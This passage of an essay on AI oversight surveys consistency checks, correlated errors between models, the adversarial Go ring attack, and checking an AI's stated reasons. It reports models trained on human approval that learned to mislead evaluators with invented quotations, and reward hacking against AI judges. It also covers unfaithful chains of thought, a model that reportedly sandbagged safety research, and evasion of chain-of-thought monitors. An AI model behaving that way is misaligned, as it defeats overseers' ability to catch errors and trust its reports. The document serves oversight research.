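Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on forecasters built from language models such as GPT-4o. Their main measure treats the stated probabilities as betting prices and calculates how much a bettor could win whatever happens. If a system gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

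−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.010, which the team set as the threshold for a failed check. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by 10 points, it is about 0.057 because the measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. A second measure counts how many standard deviations the answers lie from those of a consistent forecaster who estimates probabilities by running simulations.

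The team then compared inconsistency with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better, so a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check (betting measure) | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
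| Opposites add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording leaves the answer unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The check on opposites, probably the one an overseer would think of first, correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on one of them. The team tested only a small range of forecasters, and part of the correlation reflects that better models do better at everything. Even error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38.

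Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They also measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee, but per unit staked. They prove that making the answers consistent requires changing at least one of them by at least this profit, and that none needs to change by more. A profit of 0.01 therefore means that at least one probability is off by a percentage point or more. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, which is 3.34 points more than their sum. Spread over three bets, that gap guarantees a profit of 0.011.

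A bettor could guarantee about a hundred times as much profit against the least consistent model as against the most consistent one. The models' ranking by consistency largely matched their ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have distorted their accuracy scores.

These correlations can help an overseer choose between systems, but they don't show that a particular system's inconsistent answers are wrong more often than its consistent ones. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) provides some evidence that they are. It reports that a model's answer is more likely to be correct when the model's confidence levels in that answer and in rival answers form a valid set of probabilities.

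A well-calibrated model can still give inconsistent confidence estimates. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave the logically easier of two questions the lower confidence 31% of the time, and that common methods of improving calibration did not remove these contradictions.

### Building three checks for one recommendation

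Suppose an AI system advises a city not to evacuate a riverside district. It puts the chance of flooding at 5%, the overseer would have guessed 30%, and the city's rule is to evacuate above 10%. The overseer can't model the river but has an hour to decide.

Overseers should ask each further question in a separate session with the same data. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one query, their main test model's inconsistency almost vanished. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* points out that a model that sees related questions together can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up. The wording should otherwise stay the same, because even an irrelevant remark about having had coffee that morning made the model less consistent.

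It also helps to repeat the original question a few times. If the answers range from 4% to 6%, the overseer can ignore contradictions of a percentage point or two.

**Asking for the opposite.** The overseer asks for the chance that the district stays dry. The system answers 94%, which brings the total to 99%, close enough to 100% to pass.

The overseer makes the situation worse by raising the river level in the input by half a metre and leaving everything else unchanged. The predicted chance of flooding should not fall, and it rises to 9%, so the system passes again. Fluri and colleagues used the same idea on bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a suspect who stays in jail would have done if released. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

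The overseer can split the question into parts by asking the system for the chance of heavy rain upstream (30%), the chance of flooding if that rain comes (40%) and the chance of flooding if it doesn't (2%). Together these answers imply a 13.4% chance of flooding (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02), which contradicts the system's original answer of 5%.

The contradiction matters because 5% and 13.4% lie on opposite sides of the city's threshold. If the city evacuated only above 20%, both numbers would lead to the same decision.

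The failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The original 5% may be too low, or the system may have overstated one of the parts. If the other two parts are right, 5% requires the chance of flooding after heavy rain to be 12% rather than 40%. The overseer can check that more easily than the original 5%, because city records may show how often the district flooded after similar storms. If it flooded after 9 of the last 20, both the 12% and the recommendation are hard to believe.

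Without such records, the overseer needs to know how often the system fails the same check on ordinary recommendations. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues called one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed a check of this form 45% to 47% of the time. Suppose a system fails the check on 45% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. A failure then only doubles the odds that the recommendation is wrong. In the earlier example of a 99% accurate system and an 80% accurate overseer, the odds in the system's favour would drop from about 25 to 1 to about 12 to 1. That may justify a hold, but not an override. Failing a check that the system almost never fails when it is right would be much stronger evidence of an error.

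The overseer must also check that the relation P holds. Rotating a chessboard with pawns on it changes the game, and two wordings of a forecasting question can describe slightly different events. Some forecasts depend on the overseer's own decision. The chance that people drown is lower if the city evacuates, so every question about drowning should state whether to assume an evacuation.

### When a system passes and is still wrong

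Comparing a system's answers with each other won't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models factual questions and drew 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while other errors were much rarer. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

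Comparing repeated answers detected errors well when the wrong answers varied. A randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, where the wrong answer stayed the same, the figure was 36% to 54%, about what guessing would give. This was expected, since the team had selected those errors for their consistency, but it means an overseer learns little from asking the same question again and getting the same answer.

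KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows why the choice of check matters. Rotating the board leaves a ring intact, so a rotation check could easily have missed the problem. Recolouring one stone to break the ring did expose it, but the researchers chose that test because they already suspected the rings.

Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy once developers have aimed for it directly. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, including those on opposites and rewording. The team also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it used to make those adjustments, but its consistency on other checks and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

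Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. Moving its answers to a consistent set of probabilities improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile them also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4% worse. A model the team had trained to read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts improved the score by 9.3%, but left some contradictions.

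Training a model on consistency alone can teach it to give consistent but wrong answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a language model solve each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. At first, its accuracy on other problems roughly doubled, as it did with training on the correct answers. On the hardest training set, accuracy then collapsed while agreement rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that correctly solved a chemistry problem and a physics problem in its reasoning, then gave 0 as the final answer to both and received full reward.

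Consistency is better evidence of accuracy when the system wasn't trained specifically to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a forecaster on real outcomes reduced its contradictions, although nobody had trained it to avoid them. An overseer should therefore ask the developer which consistency checks it used in training, and keep some others private. At least one of the private checks should require the answer to change, because a system that answers 0 to everything passes any check that requires the same answer twice.

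## Getting a second opinion from other systems

A second system may expose a mistake that the first always makes, provided it doesn't make the same one. The more often both are wrong on the same case, the less an overseer can learn from their agreement.

### What agreement is worth

If two systems each err in 5% of two-way choices and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases and both are right in 90.25%. They therefore agree in 90.5% of cases, and when they agree, they are wrong about 0.3% of the time.

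Now suppose both systems are wrong in 2% of cases. Each is wrong alone in another 3%, so both are right in 92% and they agree in 94%. An agreed answer is wrong about 2.1% of the time. That is still lower than a single system's 5% error rate, but the second system now catches only 60% of the first one's errors, down from 95%.

The overlap also matters when the overseer disagrees with both systems. Suppose the overseer is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the systems. When the overseer disagrees with one of these systems, the system is right 83% of the time. If the second system gives the same answer as the first, the chance that they are right rises to 99% if the two systems' errors are independent, but only to 92% with this overlap.

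Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the systems' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong in a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

of cases. Independent errors have a correlation of 0. The 2% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

### How similar the mistakes are

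Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the team measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the example above, the systems agree in 94% of cases against an expected 90.5%, which gives 0.37 again. The team's version also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. The team sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

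Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

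When a question has many possible answers, two systems that are both wrong may give different answers, which alerts the overseer to the problem. This protection is weaker if the systems tend to choose the same wrong answer. If the two systems in the example answered four-option questions and chose their wrong answers at random, an answer they agreed on would be wrong 0.7% of the time. If they chose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, that figure would rise to 1.3%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

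Later studies suggest that a correlation of 0.37 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used questions that a program could grade. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions whose evidence was hard to find, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better.

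| Study | Systems compared | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.33–0.39 |
| Chen | 15 models from nine providers | 0.38–0.46 |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Models from six laboratories, 41 questions | 0.43 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Leading models from different providers | 0.42 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | A leading model and an open-weight one | 0.07 |

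The 0.43 comes from few questions and depends on how the researchers graded the answers. The 0.07 is more surprising because it means that agreement from a weaker system can be better evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the first system errs in 5% of cases and the second in 15%, with a correlation of only 0.07 between their errors. When they agree, they are wrong 1.6% of the time. If both systems err in 5% of cases with a correlation of 0.42, they are wrong 2.4% of the time when they agree.

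However, disagreement from the weaker system is weaker evidence that the first system is wrong. The first system is right in 79% of its disputes with the weaker one, but in only half of its disputes with an equal. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A weaker system is therefore likely to reject an output that is surprising but correct.

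### Why adding more systems helps so little

By a standard formula, k systems with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent votes. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 votes on the main set of sentence pairs, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 pairs, and the shared verdict was right on 290 of them, or 91%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. But the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

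Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on the same 17 (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Some of those 17 may be due to faulty answer keys.

Voting can even reduce accuracy. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. An overseer who already has the strongest system shouldn't let several weaker ones outvote it.

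Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families, a common remedy for shared errors, did little. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each system's accuracy also mattered, and it varied far more from pair to pair than the benefit of mixing families did.

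A second check can still catch errors that the first one missed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Five were wrong, and a second AI judge had already rejected three of them and marked a fourth as unverifiable. Five errors are too few to estimate how often a second check would catch what the first one missed.

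### Whether the Go attack beat other programs

AI systems can share weaknesses that go unnoticed until someone looks for them. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary behind their ring attack only against KataGo, then had it play two other superhuman Go programs with no further training. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Since the adversary loses to most amateurs, even these few wins suggest that both programs have a weakness like KataGo's.

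The adversary's low win rates against other programs probably understate how much those programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary plans for KataGo's replies, and other programs reply differently. People were better able to adapt the attack. Pelrine beat Leela Zero while it searched 100,000 steps per move, and others have used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. An overseer who tested Leela Zero only against the original adversary would have seen it win about 94% of its games, and might have concluded that it was a safe check on KataGo.

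Using a different type of network did not remove the weakness either. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built, though it had never played that program before, and a retrained version won most of its games. Of the remaining possible causes, the team mainly suspects self-play. A program that plays only against opponents with the same flaws may never learn to correct them.

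Win rates don't show how often two programs misjudge the same position, which is what an overseer would need to know.

### A chess team with different styles

Systems built by the same method can still help each other if they differ enough. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten chess players based on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing itself. All ten shared one network, with an extra input to select the player. All were rewarded for results, and nine were also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate.

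The researchers tested the team on positions that chess programs find hard, including blocked positions that are drawn although programs expect a win. A quickly trained AlphaZero solved only 4% of one set of 53 such positions. After it practised playing from them without seeing the solutions, it solved 96%, so the positions were hard mainly because they were unfamiliar.

The team solved more of the hard positions than a single AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. Part of the gain came from its main player, which was rewarded only for results and, on its own, matched or beat AlphaZero on most sets. The rest came from using the ten players' own evaluations to choose among their moves. Choosing this way solved 9.2% more positions than the main player on one set of about 200 and 1.7% more on another of about 500, but made almost no difference on the other three.

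Different players also solved more positions than the main player did with the same number of attempts, so the benefit did not come only from more tries.

It was hard to recognise which player was right. On one set of positions, choosing among the players gained nothing, although always picking one who had found the solution would have solved 11% more positions. In the Colombian law study, which found a similar gap, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. An overseer can therefore use a varied group to find candidate answers, but needs some other way to choose among them.

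Each system's record on similar cases can help an overseer choose which one to rely on. In full games against AlphaZero, the team's main player scored 54%. The score rose to 57% when the researchers chose a player for each opening based on the players' results in other games from that opening. The main player was the strongest overall, but not the best in any single opening.

### Patterns that only machines detect

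Several systems may agree because they have all detected a pattern that no human can see. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks how anyone could tell whether such a pattern is real. Buckner starts from images that researchers have altered to mislead a neural network. In one case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

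At least some of the patterns that such networks learn carry real information about what is in a picture. Many researchers had assumed the patterns were random noise. But noise would not have helped the networks in a 2019 experiment that Buckner describes, which were trained only on altered images and still classified ordinary new images well.

A pattern can carry information and still be an artefact, meaning a product of the method used to observe the world. Buckner's example is a lens flare, which shows the light source's position and brightness even though nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. A photographer knows how flares arise, but an overseer looking at a pattern inside a neural network usually has no comparable theory. The pattern could also be real but beyond human perception, like the contrasts in some birds' plumage that other birds can see and people can't.

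Buckner proposes asking the same question using methods that differ as much as possible. If the same pattern keeps appearing, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. However, he notes that nobody knows what to vary without knowing which part of the method produces the pattern.

The Go program KataGo misjudged rings of stones, and so did other programs, including one with a different type of network. Under Buckner's test, this agreement would have counted in favour of the judgement, even though a novice can see that it is wrong. The program with the different network was still trained by self-play, which may have caused the error.

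If a pattern still appears after the overseer changes methods, the overseer can rule out only the causes that the change removed. The pattern may be real, or it may come from something the methods still share, such as their training data. If the pattern disappears, it may still be real, because the second method may be too weak to detect it.

Buckner suggests intervention as a further test. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on a cycling route in Germany used to give him a migraine aura, a jagged shape in his field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but stopping it with medicine would not have changed the trees. Likewise, if a system predicts a protein's shape from an obscure pattern, biologists can try to alter the pattern and see whether the protein folds differently. Buckner concedes that this standard may be too strict for some sciences.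 The question stays open where nobody can intervene and every available method learned from the same data.

### What to look for in a second opinion

Different training data matters most in a second system, because two systems trained without a certain kind of case can easily both fail on it. A second AI weather model trained on the same few decades would probably be a poor check on a forecast for a record hurricane. A different method helps for a similar reason, since a physics-based forecast can also be wrong about the hurricane, but not because a training set lacked storms like it.

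A second system from a different company can still make the same mistakes as the first, so where possible the overseer should run both on past cases with known answers and count how often they are wrong together. This takes many cases, since 10 shared errors in 500 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some of the errors two systems share when the correct answers are unknown. The overseer separately asks both systems two opposite questions, such as whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both systems say yes to both questions, they share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. It misses every case where both systems consistently give the wrong answer.

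The second system should also have its own source of information, such as a different sensor, a new blood sample or a separate set of records. *FinVeriQA* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model answered financial questions from documents containing false figures. When all the evidence was corrupted, the model's accuracy fell to zero, but its repeated answers agreed with each other as often as before. A check that used the same evidence still left 65% of answers wrong and unflagged. A check against an independent source cut this to 23%.

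The second system should answer the original question before it sees the first system's answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without a reference solution. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team accounted for accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same claims separately, but they did not test this. Hiding the first answer is therefore a precaution, but it takes little effort. Once the second system has answered, the overseer can show it the first answer and ask it to look for flaws.

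## Asking the system for its reasons

An overseer who disagrees with a system can ask it to justify its answer, but the justification is hard to judge because the system is better at the task than the overseer. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two rival experts to believe without becoming an expert. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

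All five have some counterpart for an AI system. Arguments are the easiest to get but perhaps the hardest to use. A novice has to judge whether an argument's premises are true and how well they support the conclusion, and many of an expert's premises belong to the field the novice doesn't know. Goldman suggests that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice can still infer that the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are also some evidence of expertise, but he warns that a well-coached witness can produce them too. A language model replies smoothly to almost any objection, so its smoothness is hardly evidence of expertise.

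Agreement from other experts is little evidence if they would have agreed with any claim. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, and AI systems with correlated errors raise a similar problem. Benchmark scores and audits can be used to appraise an AI system, but the appraisers, like the overseer, may be less competent than the system, as AlphaGo's developers were at Go.

The closest thing a system has to an interest is whatever its training rewarded, and its developer also has commercial interests. A system can also have biases that nobody intended. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The overseer is better able to check track records than Goldman's novice, because an AI system can be run again on thousands of old cases.

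### Whether a novice can use these criteria

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people do use them, but he argues that using them well enough to settle a real dispute takes expertise the novice lacks. A well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who debates badly, so winning the argument mostly shows familiarity and rhetorical skill. Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, but scientists have to rely on each other's work, and judging how much reliance is healthy takes knowledge of the particular field. In Levy's view, people can use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which doesn't help someone who began by trusting the wrong people.

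The objection seems right about arguments. It is weaker when the overseer can count something instead of judging it, such as the number of errors two systems share on past cases. But the overseer still has to trust the experts who supplied the correct answers to those cases.

### Reasons the overseer can check

People can check some reasons that they could not have found themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI reporting that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI highlights the route, they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A faulty route doesn't prove that no route exists, so the check is better at confirming the AI's answer than at refuting it.

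Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to check. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people working with an AI and its explanations did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. In 24 cases the explanation did not allow checking, and typically highlighted which words or features had influenced the AI. The team failed to beat both in 21 of these. In the other three it succeeded, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five cases the explanation allowed checking, and all five teams beat both.

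The match is suspiciously perfect. Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the results were already public, so hindsight may have helped. Still, the explanations that failed made people trust the AI more, whether or not it was right. When the AI is much more competent than the person, that extra trust can raise the team's accuracy, but only because the person has stopped overseeing.

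Few surprising outputs come with anything as convenient as a highlighted route, but the overseer can ask for details one at a time and check those. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this justifies accepting a claim. Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against the records. If there is a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and one conflict, ten random checks would miss it about 90% of the time.

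Spot checks are much stronger when a single error shows up in many places. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a classic test of whether a computer has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. The reviewer multiplies both the tables and the claimed result by a random string of zeros and ones and compares the outcomes. A wrong result fails each test at least half the time, so it passes five tests at most once in 32. In both examples the reviewer has to choose at random what to check, because details that the system picks show only that it can find some that hold up.

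More checks also give reviewers more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and rejects the claim at the first failure, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to 77% with five checks and 60% with ten. Zhang and colleagues provide theory, along with simulations in which AI models play both parts, but they have not tried the method on people. They cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

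### How training on approval changes explanations

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. This rewards correct outputs only to the extent that the raters can recognize them as correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real evaluators. In a reading task, 35 people recruited online saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and compared outputs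 from before and after the approval training, without telling the evaluators which was which.

The team tried two reward models for reading, one built from ratings of such arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. For programming, it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
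|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, readers ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group was slacking.

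Training removed the signs people use to catch a model's errors. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and backed by invented quotations and statistics that looked authoritative. Its wrong programs were also harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

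An overseer therefore learns less from finding an argument convincing. If readers accepted 90% of right answers, a reader's acceptance in the first row multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 2.2 before the training (90 divided by 41) and by only 1.4 after it.

The exact figures won't carry over to other settings, because the models were small (about 7 billion parameters) and three minutes is not long for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). But the cause, rewarding approval, probably will. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. An overseer should therefore ask the developer whether training rewarded the system for being right or for seeming right to someone.

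A similar pattern has since appeared in a stronger model judged by an AI instead of humans. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. The judge's approval kept rising while the trained model's accuracy on unseen problems fell. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

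### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it shows how the model actually reached its answer.

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and looking for cases where the model switches to C. In those cases the hint evidently determined the answer, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate for reasoning models at under 20%. In one trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, an analysis of the model's internal activity found that the model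 had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

These are older models, and planted hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which a model could answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X, with reasoning to support each answer.

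Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and a third in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. An overseer with access to the chain of thought can test whether the model needs it by cutting it short, or by inserting an error, and letting the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed those steps, although it may also have noticed the error and corrected it without writing the correction down.

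A bad reason in the chain of thought is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that all is well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a stray remark in the input drove the output, and that such influences appear in the chain of thought 25% of the time. If the remark doesn't appear there, the chance that it drove the output drops only to 43%.

A model may also leave things out deliberately. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do so, and OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

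When the overseer can check the AI's stated reasons directly, it matters less whether those reasons produced the output. For example, a route through a maze is valid however the AI found it. Faithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning matters more when the overseer wants to know whether a surprising output comes from a different objective or a malfunction, or whether the same fault will affect the next output.

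### Learning the idea and applying it to new cases

Teaching is a harder test of a system's reasons than persuasion. A student who has only been won over will usually do no better on the next problem, while one who has learned something should. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero. They did not ask the program for an explanation, which it can't give. They extracted the ideas from its network:

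1. For each chess position, AlphaZero's network computes thousands of internal values. The team represented a concept as a list of weights, v, that turns those values, z, into a single score, v·z.
2. It took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that the search rejected. It then looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute weights such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, it reversed the inequality.
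3. To find advanced ideas, it used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.
4. It tested whether each concept was teachable. AlphaZero trained an earlier version of itself on positions that illustrated the concept, and the team checked whether this student then chose AlphaZero's move in new positions of the same kind. As a comparison, it trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
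5. It tested whether each remaining concept was new to humans. It tried to reconstruct v from patterns in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of human positions. It kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games reproduced better, which removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then solved puzzles built from these concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and main calculations. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The team published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

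| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from another square and provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move looked minor, but it made a queen sacrifice work in one critical line. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

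All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. Pooling all the puzzles and treating them as independent gives a plausible range of about 3 to 39 percentage points for the 21-point gain. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group studied other strong moves for the same length of time. On one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Strong players can probably learn something from such examples, but the experiment doesn't show how much, or which concepts are learnable.

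Even a larger sample would not show whether what the grandmasters learned was correct, because they scored a point for agreeing with AlphaZero, and people can learn a system's mistakes as well as its insights. With enough examples, a player could probably learn to predict KataGo's wrong evaluations of rings. Being taught gives the overseer a rule they can apply themselves, but they still have to test it on cases where the right answer is known. Failure to learn the rule is weak evidence against an output, since some sound ideas may be too hard to teach. Teaching and testing take time, so they suit an overseer who expects the same kind of surprise again better than one who has to decide within the hour.

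### Hearing two systems argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides between them. Researchers hope each system will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer.

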